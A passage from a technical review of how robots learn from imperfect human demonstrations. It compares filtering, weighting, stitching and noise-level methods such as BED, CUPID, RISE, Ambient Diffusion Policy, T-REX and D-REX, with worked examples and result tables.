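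The benefit of imperfect demonstrations depends on how reliably the policy recovers from its mistakes. Suppose a policy trained on flawless data misses 15% of grasps and never retries, so it succeeds 85% of the time. Another policy, trained on imperfect data, might miss 25% of grasps but recover from 80% of the misses. Its success rate would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 95%. If it recovered from only 20% of the misses, the rate would be 80%, and the flawless data would have been the better choice.

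Rahmatizadeh and colleagues did not train a policy on clean demonstrations for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their results show that the same imperfect data can be useless or excellent depending on the learner. A network with no memory that predicted a single average movement never completed either task, while one that remembered earlier states and could represent several possible next movements achieved the results above.

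The clumsy successes in Layman V1.0 presumably contained recoveries too, yet they were as harmful as the failures. This may be because a recovery has to recur often enough for a policy to learn it. The training data for a Square policy in Layman V1.0 included 20 of these clumsy successes from several people, each struggling in their own way, whereas Rahmatizadeh's policies had hundreds of recordings from one person, who probably corrected the same few mistakes in much the same way.

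### Situations nobody demonstrated

Even flawless demonstrations can teach badly if they all show the same thing. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured this by treating a task as a set of situations that the robot should handle. They define two scores:

efficacy = situations the robot handles correctly / situations it should handle

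efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

A robot that can pick 80 of the 100 plants in a tray after five demonstrations has an efficacy of 0.8 and an efficiency of 0.16. Sena and Howard distinguish three ways teaching fails. An incorrect demonstration is not an example of the task. Demonstrations they call "ambiguous" are really redundant, so similar to earlier ones that the robot gains almost nothing from them. Undemonstrated states are situations the robot still cannot handle when the teacher stops.

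In Sena and Howard's second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery guided a robot arm by hand to pick plants from a tray and drop them in a bin. Across all groups, Sena and Howard counted only 10 incorrect demonstrations, compared with 150 redundant ones and 2,430 cases of a plant that the robot had not learned to pick. The count of incorrect demonstrations includes only those for the wrong plant, not clumsy movements. Even so, these novices' main problem was that they did not know which examples the robot still needed.

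Feedback helped most when it showed people how the robot performed across the whole tray. People who watched the robot try five plants spread across the tray after every demonstration reached an average efficiency of 23.5%. The average was 15.3% for those who chose the test plants themselves, 13.9% for those who saw the robot repeat what they had just shown it, and 12.8% for those who got no feedback during teaching. Repeating the last demonstration did have one advantage, since nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant.

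The group with the best feedback taught more efficiently but did not end up with a more capable robot. It left 827 plants untaught, the most of any group, compared with 499 in the group without feedback. The group gave fewer demonstrations. Sessions lasted 15 minutes and each test took about 25 seconds, so running five tests after every demonstration left time for at most seven demonstrations. People may also have stopped too soon.

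An earlier experiment by Sena and Howard avoided this trade-off. Thirty novices taught a small arm to move through a maze from anywhere in a starting area. When a screen showed which starting points the robot could already handle, median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%, and everyone taught the robot to handle nearly the whole area. Only seven people did reasonably well without the display. The abstract reports an improvement of about 180%, but the new figure is about 1.8 times the old one, an increase of about 76%.

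Demonstrations can cover many situations and still be consistent. A good teacher varies where the plant stands but reaches for it the same way each time. Many novices instead demonstrate the same few plants with a different motion each time.

Training can improve novices' demonstrations. Sun and colleagues randomly divided 20 novices into two equal groups, and each novice practised 90 demonstrations. One group practised with a headset display showing a corridor for the path, a target angle for the grasp and a speed bar, while the other had no guidance. Both then recorded 30 demonstrations per task with the display off. Robots taught by the guided group had success rates that were on average 63 percentage points higher with blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task. Two months later, without a refresher, the advantage was 24 points on grasping around an obstacle and 39 on picking up fruit.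 With ten people per group and ten robot trials per policy, the exact figures are uncertain, but the immediate gains are too large to dismiss. Sun and colleagues had checked that every original demonstration succeeded, so the groups differed in how they completed the tasks.

### Measuring quality before training

The only sure way to measure the usefulness of a set of demonstrations is to train a policy on it and count how often the policy succeeds. That takes hours and may mean testing a robot in someone's kitchen, where it will make mistakes, so researchers look for quicker and safer ways to estimate usefulness.

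Demonstrators' ratings of themselves are only a partial guide to the quality of their data. *RoboCrowd* (2024), which collected demonstrations from members of the public, compared these ratings with quality scores assigned by hand. People who rated themselves low produced worse data on average, but the scores of those who rated themselves highly ranged from low to high. A smooth performance in the tutorial also predicted later quality only loosely.

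Duration is a simple alternative measure of demonstration quality. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices usually move more slowly than experts, and in robomimic the average demonstration length rises steadily from the better operators to the worse. But duration can be misleading, because a demonstration may be slow because the operator was careful, and a fast one may still contain mistakes.

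Sojib and colleagues propose measuring smoothness instead. Their method splits the gripper's path into slow and fast oscillations and adds up the power at all frequencies. Jerky corrections add power at high frequencies, so a high total should indicate a poor demonstration. The calculation takes about ten seconds for a dataset of 300 demonstrations, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods. The half of each dataset with the lowest totals had an average skill grade of 2.47 to 2.67 on a three-point scale. A random half would average 1.99, and the best possible half 2.67.

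However, the score may not measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. The score as defined therefore rises with the length of the recording and the gripper's distance from the origin of the coordinate system, regardless of how smooth the movement is. If the gripper stays at about the same distance, doubling the duration quadruples the score. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with path length and jerk but not with duration, which might work equally well as a measure.

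Sojib and colleagues also tested the method with the kind of people who will teach home robots. Five residents of a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. The researchers used these to fine-tune π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions). With all of a person's demonstrations, the robot opened the microwave in 15% of trials on average. Using only the best-scoring 60% of demonstrations raised the success rate to 38%.

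## Should bad demonstrations be discarded, given less weight or used in part?

Discarding the worst recordings helped with the microwave task, and it works well when good demonstrations are plentiful and the bad ones are easy to recognise. When good demonstrations are scarce, methods that use part of the bad ones have done better. In one simulated task with 20 expert demonstrations and 80 poorer ones, a robot succeeded 8% of the time after copying only the expert demonstrations and 34% after copying all 100. It reached 56% with a method that used the poorer data to find routes back to the expert's path.

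### Discarding whole demonstrations

Somebody or something has to decide which recordings are bad. Sojib and Begum, who collected the Layman V1.0 dataset from novices, automated the decision with BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery). BED trains a policy by cloning and, at the same time, learns a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each demonstration. In its simplest form, it minimises

Σ wᵢ · (average squared error of the policy on demonstration i), subject to Σ wᵢ = m · N

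Here N is the number of demonstrations and m is the share that the user presumes to be good. The fixed total prevents the sum from being brought to zero by setting every weight to zero. The sum is then smallest when the weight sits on demonstrations that the policy can predict well. As a demonstration loses weight, the policy fits it less closely, so the error on it grows and its weight tends to fall further. The full version also penalises demonstrations whose path strays from the weighted average path. After training, BED rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and trains a new policy on the demonstrations with weight 1.

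This assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and that the good ones resemble one another while the bad ones vary. Sojib and Begum compare the second assumption to Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

The BED filter undid most of the harm from novices' failures in Layman V1.0, raising the success rate from 0.23 to 0.52 on Square and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the spoon task. Across all five tasks, it missed 15 of the 104 novice failures and 8 of the 104 clumsy successes. It missed more of the staged errors (27 of 104), which look more like good demonstrations.

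These tests were somewhat easier for BED because Sojib and Begum set m to 0.8, the true share of good demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot at home would have to guess that share. If only 15 of 150 demonstrations are bad and m is 0.8, BED would discard about 30, including about 15 good ones.

### When several people make the same mistake

A shared mistake can make BED fail even if most people do the task correctly. Suppose ten people try to lift a cup that must rise 4 centimetres to clear a shelf edge. Six succeed, lifting it by 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 centimetres. The other four stop at 3 centimetres because the joystick lags. A policy that averages all ten attempts would lift the cup by 5.7 centimetres and clear the edge.

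With m = 0.6, BED keeps the six recordings that agree best. These are the four mistakes and the lifts of 5 and 6 centimetres, whose squared distances from their average add up to 8.8, compared with 17.5 for the six correct lifts. The new average is 3.8 centimetres, so the policy now hits the shelf every time, although it worked without the filter. If six people had made the mistake instead of four, BED would have kept only the mistakes.

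BED can keep more than one correct method, though. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 demonstrations of a robot moving a pot. The robot took the left handle in 20 and the right handle in 20, and the other 20 contained errors. BED identified all the faulty demonstrations and kept both correct ways of gripping, because its network had learned to encode the two similarly. But the two were equally common, so this was an easier case than a rare correct method competing with a common mistake.

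### Judging a demonstration by its effect on the robot

Agreement between demonstrators is only a proxy for what matters, which is whether a demonstration helps the robot succeed. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate this more directly. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation, and score each rollout +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then calculate how giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would have changed the probability of the actions in those rollouts. This calculation uses gradients of the training loss, so nobody has to retrain the policy once for every demonstration. Roughly,

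influence = average over rollouts of (score × increase in the probability of the rollout's actions)

Demonstrations that made failed actions more likely get low scores, and CUPID removes the lowest-scoring ones.

In one CUPID experiment, which resembles the shared mistake with the cup, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into position and one third lifted it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time, while policies trained on data chosen by CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

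A filter based on consistency did not solve this problem. DemInf, from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scores demonstrations by the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score is high when actions vary over the whole task but the next action is easy to predict from the current state. Lifting the bin involved more varied movements than sliding it, so DemInf gave the lifting demonstrations lower scores, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a filter that, like CUPID, learns from the robot's rollouts, but it has to compare successful rollouts with failed ones, and here no rollouts succeeded.

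CUPID is less practical for home robots because a flawed policy has to run dozens of times before the method can filter demonstrations. Agia and colleagues also used only demonstrations that completed the task, so their results do not show how well the method handles novices' failures.

Even a good filter can remove too much. On robomimic's Square task, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for the easier Lift task. Hejna and colleagues used 60 demonstrations, half of them deliberately poor, to train a real arm to put a pen in a cup. Training on the half that DemInf rated highest worked much better than training on a random half but slightly worse than training on all 60, so the robot still seemed to benefit from the larger dataset.

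### Removing only the bad moments

Discarding a whole recording also discards any good grasps and recoveries in it. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robot-learning competition, reports that one team filtered recordings by length. The team observed that undesirable behaviour can fill much of a flawed recording, while recoveries take up little of it. The paper recommends classifying each segment as progress, failure or recovery and removing only the harmful segments.

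GiB (Good in Bad) extends BED by removing individual subtasks. Sojib and colleagues first use BED to find demonstrations that look good throughout. A script then splits every recording into subtasks, using cues such as the gripper opening. For each subtask, GiB calculates the average and spread of the network's internal features in the good demonstrations. It measures how far every recorded subtask lies from that average, relative to the spread, and removes a preset number of the farthest ones. The robot can therefore still learn from the drawer-closing part of a recording that contains a bad grasp.

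Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 65% with all the data, 71% after BED and 73% after GiB. The gains were larger on a real arm that had to pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. Its success rate was 15% with all the data, 45% after BED and 70% after GiB.

The result on the real arm is hard to interpret, because a policy trained on only the 40 good demonstrations also succeeded just 15% of the time. If GiB's advantage came only from removing errors, this policy should have done about as well as GiB. Either the flawed recordings contained very useful segments, or success varied a lot from one training run to the next. Two of the researchers staged the errors, because letting novices make them on the real arm seemed unsafe. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that their script can split recordings wrongly when someone repeats a failed step,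 which novices often do.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes individual moments instead. It trains a network to estimate how much time normally separates two camera images. If the images were taken two seconds apart but the network estimates half a second, the robot is 1.5 seconds behind schedule. SCIZOR combines each moment's delay with the average for its recording and removes the moment if the result is too large. It also removes near-duplicates, so that common movements don't crowd out rare ones.

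Compared with training on all the data, SCIZOR raised success by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic and by 32.9 points on real-robot tasks. The real-robot data came from policies whose errors people had corrected during the run, so the same recording often contained both good and bad moments. SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2 points on these tasks but did not beat it on robomimic, where quality depends mainly on who recorded the demonstration. This suggests that removing moments helps most when quality changes within a recording. However, part of the real-robot gain came from removing duplicates, since the full method reached 79.6% success and removing only slow moments reached 64.2%.

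Finer filtering is also more likely to remove essential actions. Hejna and colleagues decided against using DemInf on individual moments because it is hard to predict when a gripper should close, even in expert data. A filter that favours predictable actions would keep the easy movement towards the object and remove the grasp. SCIZOR has a similar problem with tasks that involve waiting or stirring, where a useful action produces no visible progress.

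A more detailed filter does not always produce a better policy. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested choosing a separate quality measure for each phase of a task. On three tasks involving contact, this was never the best of the three strategies compared, and it was the worst on two of the tasks. The paper recommends looking for one measure that detects the defect in question.

### Giving bad data less weight

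Weighting avoids having to make a yes-or-no decision about each recording. Weighted cloning looks for the policy that maximises

Σ w(s, a) · log π_θ(a | s), over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Ordinary cloning gives every demonstration a weight of 1, and discarding a demonstration gives it a weight of 0. If seven people lift the cup and three push it into the shelf edge, giving each push a weight of 0.1 raises the probability that the robot lifts the cup from 0.7 to 7 / (7 + 0.3), or about 0.96. The mistake becomes rarer, but the robot still hits the shelf about 4% of the time.

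The most direct way to get the weights is to have people label or rank the recordings, but Sojib and Begum consider it unrealistic to expect that much extra work from home users. A learner can also estimate each demonstrator's skill and give more weight to the skilled ones. Sojib and Begum object that novices' skill changes over time. Someone who struggles with the first five demonstrations may do the next fifteen well, so a single weight for that person would be wrong for both sets of demonstrations.

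Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish expert data from the rest. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) analyses a version in which the classifier estimates this ratio:

w(s, a) = frequency of (s, a) in expert data / frequency of (s, a) in all data

A state-action pair that makes up 2% of the expert data and 0.5% of all data gets a weight of 4, and a pair the expert never produced gets a weight of 0. Multiplying each pair's frequency in the combined data by its weight gives its frequency in the expert data, so the policy trains as if all the data came from the expert. This lets novice actions that match the expert's serve as additional examples.

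The classifier is less reliable when the expert data are heavily outnumbered, according to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026). If five in every hundred pairs are expert, a classifier that labels every pair "non-expert" is right 95% of the time. This is a serious problem because a shortage of expert data is the main reason for using the other data.

Weights can also be based on how well the demonstrated actions agree with each other, which requires no labels. BCND trains a policy by cloning, gives more weight to actions that this policy considers likely, and repeats until the most common action in each state dominates. It is vulnerable to shared mistakes for the same reason as BED. A single struggling novice can also skew the policy by returning to the same state many times and doing the wrong thing each time. In Sojib and Begum's tests on five tasks,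 BCND's success rate never exceeded 22%. However, they did not tune it, and its policy had no memory of earlier states, so the comparison does not show how well agreement-based weighting can work.

Even a perfect classifier gives a weight of zero to a state that the expert never visited, so the robot learns nothing about how to get out of it. Novices may have visited that state often, and some of their movements may have led back to states the expert did visit.

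### Finding a route back to the expert's path

Suppose an expert always starts with a square nut close to its peg, while novices carry the nut all over the table and then miss the peg. The novices are poor models for placing the nut, but their recordings show how to bring it from the far side of the table to the place where the expert starts. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed RISE (Robust Imitation by Stitching from Experts) to use this information. It works as follows:

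1. Every step in the expert data gets a reward of 1, and every step in the other data gets 0. Nobody has to grade individual movements or write a reward function for the task.
2. Two networks learn the value functions Q(s, a) and V(s) from all the data. Since only expert steps earn rewards, actions that lead to the expert's path get high values.
3. A diffusion policy learns to imitate all the data, good and bad. Its job is to propose actions that someone might plausibly take.
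4. When the robot has to act, the diffusion policy proposes 64 actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q.

V should reflect the better actions in each state, since the robot will choose among them. RISE does this with expectile regression, which minimises squared errors but weights them nine times as heavily when V is too low as when it is too high. If two equally common actions have Q values of 0 and 10, ordinary regression would set V to their average, 5, while expectile regression sets it to 9. Setting V to the highest Q over all possible actions would let overestimates for untried actions distort it.

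A small example shows how values can join two recordings. A novice moves the nut from A to B and then to X, where it falls off the table. An expert moves it from C to D and then onto the peg. B and C are almost the same place. If the discount factor is 0.9, the values are:

- D to the peg: 1, because this is the last expert step
- C to D: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9
- B to X: 0, because no expert step follows
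- B and C, treated as one state: 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.71, by expectile regression
- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 1.71 ≈ 1.54

The novice's first move now has a high value, even though that attempt ended with the nut on the floor. The best route from A, which nobody demonstrated in full, follows the novice to B and then the expert to D and the peg.

In practice, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. Huang and colleagues found that the Q network usually gave sensible values close to the recorded data, but the diffusion policy copied the recordings too narrowly. At B, it would propose only the novice's move towards X, so the robot could not choose the expert's move, however high a value the Q network gave it.

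RISE therefore smooths the diffusion policy in two ways. It penalizes the network's weights, which limits how sharply the policy's proposals can change between similar states. It also swaps actions between recordings. If the camera images at B and C are similar enough, RISE adds a training example that pairs state B with the expert's action at C. The robot can then consider both moves at B and choose the better one.

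### RISE compared with copying

Huang and colleagues tested RISE on three simulated tasks and one real task with suboptimal, partial or failed demonstrations. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Task | Expert + other demonstrations | Clone expert only | Clone everything | RISE without smoothing | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 20 + 80 | 8 | 34 | 41 | 56 |
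| Mug into drawer (simulated) | 20 + 85 | 31 | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| Tip and insert block (simulated) | 10 + 100 | 20 | 23 | 36 | 36 |
| Attach table leg (real) | 50 + 150 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Cloning all the demonstrations helped a lot with the nut, made little difference with the mug and the block, and failed completely with the real table leg. The type of extra data probably explains much of this. For the nut, the extra data was 80 clumsy but successful demonstrations from robomimic's "worse" operators, which were well worth copying when there were only 20 expert demonstrations. For the table leg, all 150 extra recordings showed someone picking up the leg and failing to insert it. These made up three quarters of the data, so a policy that copied everything mostly learned to repeat the failed insertions.

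RISE had the highest success rate on all four tasks, but its lead was small on two of them. On the block task, smoothing added almost nothing. Huang and colleagues turned off action swapping for both the block and the nut, so the gains on those tasks came from the value function and a mild smoothness penalty. On the table leg, RISE succeeded in 20 of 40 trials, compared with 10 of 40 for cloning the expert. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one task. A rival method that copies non-expert segments only where they lead into expert states succeeded 30% of the time.

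RISE also learned from undirected play. In five simulated tasks, the expert data covered only a small range of starting positions, while people had moved the objects around the whole table during play. Cloning everything succeeded at most 2% of the time, because random movements are a bad guide to any particular goal. RISE succeeded 51% of the time on the nut task and 71% on inserting a block, compared with 19% and 15% for cloning the expert. On a real task, placing a lampshade on its stand, cloning everything raised success from 17.5% to 45%, but RISE reached 82.5%.

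The non-expert data can include the robot's own failures. Huang and colleagues ran a policy, added its successful rollouts to the expert data and its failed ones to the non-expert data, and trained again. After two rounds, success rose from 20% to 60% on the lampshade task and from 26% to 49% on inserting a block. RISE can learn where a movement leads even if nobody intended the movement, but someone has to sort the rollouts into successes and failures.

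Smoothing can do harm where precision matters. Treating two nearby states as interchangeable is safe when the robot is carrying a nut across the table, but not when it is holding a needle one millimetre from a hole. On a threading task, RISE succeeded 23% of the time, only slightly more than the 17% for cloning the expert. Huang and colleagues had to tune the swapping distance for each task, and they found cases where the expert and non-expert data were too far apart to join.

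The rewards are also limited because they measure whether the robot is on the expert's path, not whether it has completed the task. If a novice finds a good solution that never approaches the expert's path, every step gets a value close to zero. Mistakes in the expert data also get the full reward.

### Using bad data only at certain noise levels

A demonstration can also be good in one respect and bad in another from start to finish. Someone with shaky hands may take a sensible route around every obstacle, so cutting out segments would not remove the tremor and keep the route. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing how a diffusion policy is trained.

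Training a diffusion policy normally uses every recording at every noise level, from very faint to overwhelming. Ambient Diffusion Policy uses good data at all noise levels but suboptimal data only at levels above one threshold, below another, or in both ranges. The rest of the training can stay the same.

This works because the policy learns different things at different noise levels. Wei and colleagues found that robot data has much more power in slow, large movements than in fast, small ones. Noise therefore hides the fine details first. If someone's hand shakes by half a centimetre while steering around a box, noise of a few centimetres covers the shaking but leaves a thirty-centimetre detour visible. At high noise levels, the shaky recording looks much like a smooth one, so the policy can safely learn the route from it. The policy learns the fine movement from good data at low noise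 levels.

A demonstration with good details but the wrong overall plan is useful for training at low noise levels. When only a little noise remains, the network can remove it using only the moments just before and after, not the whole movement. It can therefore learn how to grasp a block from a demonstration in which the person then puts the block in the wrong bin.

Wei and colleagues set the upper threshold either by trying several values or by training a classifier to tell noisy good data from noisy suboptimal data. With the classifier, the threshold is the lowest noise level at which it can barely tell the two apart.

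They compared the method with discarding all the suboptimal data and with co-training, which mixes both kinds of data and gives each dataset a weight:

loss = α · (loss on good data) + (1 − α) · (loss on suboptimal data)

In a simulated maze, Wei and colleagues had 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jerky ones from a planning program that takes little compute. A policy trained on the smooth paths alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Co-training and Ambient Diffusion Policy both exceeded 99%, but co-training produced about twice as much squared acceleration, a measure of jerkiness. They also trained a policy using only jerky paths at high noise levels and only smooth paths at low ones. It succeeded 99.0% of the time and moved as smoothly as Ambient Diffusion Policy, which is good evidence that the route and the fine movement come from different noise levels.

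Ambient Diffusion Policy had its clearest advantage over weighting in a block-sorting task. In 50 demonstrations, the robot put red and blue blocks in the correct bins, and in another 200 it put them in the opposite bins. The method used the 200 wrong demonstrations only at low noise levels.

| Training method | Blocks placed in any bin | Placed blocks in the correct bin | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
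| Discard the wrong demonstrations | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Co-training with the best weight found | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Ambient Diffusion Policy | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

Discarding the demonstrations that sorted by the wrong rule preserved the correct rule but left too few examples of grasping. Co-training on them improved the grasping but also taught the wrong rule. No single weight could solve this, because a weight increases or reduces the influence of the grasp and the rule together.

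The method also worked on real robots when trained on a small set of task demonstrations and Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of data from many robots and tasks. On a task of putting objects in a drawer, training on 50 good demonstrations alone gave a task-completion score of 68.2%. Co-training added 2 to 3 points, and Ambient Diffusion Policy scored up to 12 points more than co-training. With 150 good demonstrations, training on them alone reached 80.1%, so the extra data mattered less. On a block-stacking task, Ambient Diffusion Policy built towers up to 33% taller than co-training did. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the exact differences are uncertain.

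Wei and colleagues tested the method on suboptimal data from planning programs, simulations, other robots and a deliberately reversed task, but not on novices' failures. Novices' errors may be harder to separate by noise level. A tremor is fast and small, but a lagging joystick that makes everyone overshoot by three centimetres produces a slow, steady error. Noise strong enough to hide the overshoot would also hide much of the useful information about the route. If the novice then drops the cup, the recording may be misleading at both low and high noise levels, because the timing of the release is a fine detail and the failure to reach the shelf is part of the overall movement.

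## How can a robot infer the goal behind a clumsy attempt?

A robot can infer what makes some attempts better than others, then try to do better on that measure than any demonstration. It can also treat each recorded action as a rough indication of the one the person intended. Both approaches have produced policies that outperform their teachers or ordinary behavioral cloning, but the inferred goal can be wrong in ways that standard tests miss. In one simulated task, a learned reward ranked 97% of unseen pairs of attempts correctly, yet the robot trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time.

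### Why imitation stops near the demonstrator's level

A policy that copies its teacher's actions usually performs about as well as the teacher. Averaging can remove random slips, and RISE can join the good parts of different recordings, but neither trains the robot to move more directly than any demonstrator did.

Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning share this limit. The robot learns a reward and then finds its own way to earn it, but it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations close to optimal. If a novice always carries the cup to the shelf in a long arc, that reward has to favour long arcs, and the robot will learn to make them too.

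Comparing attempts gives the robot more information about the goal. Suppose the novice makes one long arc and one shorter arc, and judges the shorter one better. If the robot infers from this judgement a reward that favours shorter paths, that reward will score a straight line above both arcs.

### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method that learns a reward from attempts ranked from worst to best. It doesn't need attempts labelled as successes or failures, as some other methods do, so every attempt can be poor. It also needs only the states from each attempt, not the demonstrator's actions.

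A neural network gives each state a reward, and R is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. For any two attempts, the totals give a probability that the second is better:

P(attempt 2 is better) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the network to minimise the pairwise ranking loss:

loss = −Σ log P(the higher-ranked attempt is better), over all ranked pairs

Suppose one attempt makes 2 units of progress towards the shelf and a better one makes 5. If the network gives a reward of 0.5 per unit, the totals are 1 and 2.5. The probability that the second attempt is better is then 12.18 / (2.72 + 12.18), or 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. A reward of zero everywhere would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves away from the all-zero reward, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations. A reward of −0.5 per unit would raise the loss to 1.70.

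The learned reward also applies to attempts nobody has made. At 0.5 per unit, 9 units of progress would score 4.5, well above the best demonstration. T-REX then uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that maximizes the total reward, which favors policies that go beyond 5 units.

But the ranking does not guarantee that the reward keeps rising. A reward that stops increasing after 5 units or falls after 6 would fit the two attempts just as well. How the network generalises from the demonstrated states determines which of these rewards it learns.

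A dozen attempts give only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network, so T-REX compares short fragments of the attempts instead. In its simulated walking tasks, it used 5,000 pairs of 50-step fragments and labeled the fragment from the better attempt as the better one. These labels are sometimes wrong, because a bad attempt can contain a good stretch.

### How far T-REX got beyond its demonstrations

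Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated bodies that had to run forward as far as possible. They took demonstrations from a program at early stages of learning to run and ranked them by the true distance travelled. The table compares the distances achieved by T-REX, by a form of cloning that infers the missing actions, and by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

| Body and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX | True reward |
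|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

With the nine worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, the policy still crawled like the demonstrator, but much faster. On Ant, better demonstrations did not help, and the policy trained on them did far worse than the demonstrator. The learned reward for Ant was only loosely related to the true one.

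A policy trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrations. GAIL rewards a policy for being hard to tell apart from the demonstrator, yet on Hopper its policy travelled 8.1 after training on demonstrations that reached at most 3.7.

The researchers also tested T-REX on Atari video games, a common benchmark for learning methods in 2019. They hid the score and the number of lives so the network could not simply read them. T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations per game by a partly trained program, and it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games.

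In another test, T-REX learned from demonstrations by human players. It outscored the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). But it did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman, and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Both of these games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims.

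These novice attempts were ranked by true game score, which a person teaching a household robot would not have. In a separate test, online workers watched pairs of videos of the program's attempts and chose the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority was right only 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Home use would require learning from both novice demonstrations and human rankings, which neither test combined.

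The order in which demonstrations were made might sometimes be enough to rank them, without anyone having to judge their quality. When Brown and colleagues ranked the running demonstrations by when the program had produced them, T-REX reached 51.4 with the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations and 10.7 with the worst Hopper ones. A person who practises a task twenty times probably improves too, although fatigue or boredom can make later attempts worse.

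### Making the ranking with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for human rankings with D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation). It works as follows:

1. Train a policy by cloning the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, a quarter of the actions are random.
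3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy as the best.
4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX, then train a new policy on the reward.

If the cup stays upright in the clean runs and tips over in the noisy ones, the reward will favour an upright cup. Anything equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. The method assumes that the cloned policy is clearly better than random movement and that more noise makes it worse. In Brown and colleagues' tests on two running tasks and seven Atari games, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

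There is a mathematical reason why a ranking gives the robot more information than a set of good demonstrations. A reward function can make the expert's behaviour optimal while giving equal scores to a near miss and a disaster. Ranking the near miss above the disaster rules out that reward function.

Suppose the reward is w₁ × progress + w₂ × smoothness, with unknown weights. One attempt scores 5 for progress and 1 for smoothness, and another scores 2 and 3. If the first is better, then 5w₁ + w₂ > 2w₁ + 3w₂, or 3w₁ > 2w₂. This rules out half of the possible combinations of weights. If each further comparison cut the space in a random direction, seven comparisons would on average remove about 99% of the possibilities.

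Real comparisons are less informative because they overlap. In D-REX, every pair compares the same cloned policy at two different noise levels, so the hundredth pair may rule out almost no possible goals beyond those the first ten already ruled out.

Another result in the paper gives a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator:

room for improvement > policy mismatch + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

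The room for improvement is how much better the best possible policy is than the demonstrator. The policy mismatch measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the right-hand side, compared with a maximum total of 100 if the reward never exceeds 1. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, which is encouraging for novices. However, the formula uses the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration visited.

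### What the game scores show

The Atari scores of the two methods come from different demonstrations, so each method should be compared with its own best demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
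| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

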